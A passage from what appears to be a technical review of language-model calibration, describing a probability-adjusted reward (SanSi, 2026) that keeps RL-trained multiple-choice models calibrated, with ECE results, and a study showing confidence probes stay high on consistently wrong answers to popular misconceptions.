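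The first three methods repair probabilities after training has distorted them. A developer can also preserve them during training, either by using a strong KL penalty, which also limits what the model learns, or by changing the reward. *SanSi* (2026) changes the reward for a model that chooses among fixed options. The reward for a sampled option is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. At 90% probability, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one earns −0.9, so the reward no longer pushes the model toward certainty. On average, the update follows the gradient of the Brier score. Over three seeds, ECE was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training, at similar accuracy. Reinforcement learning can therefore train calibrated probabilities directly, at least when the model can list its options. Nobody seems to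 have tried this reward on free text, where there are too many possible answers to list.

Popular misconceptions remain a problem for both kinds of calibration. Xi and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders and selected the questions on which the model chose the same wrong answer every time. The probe still gave these answers an average confidence of 0.67, and the other sources of confidence they tried gave values between 0.65 and 0.89.
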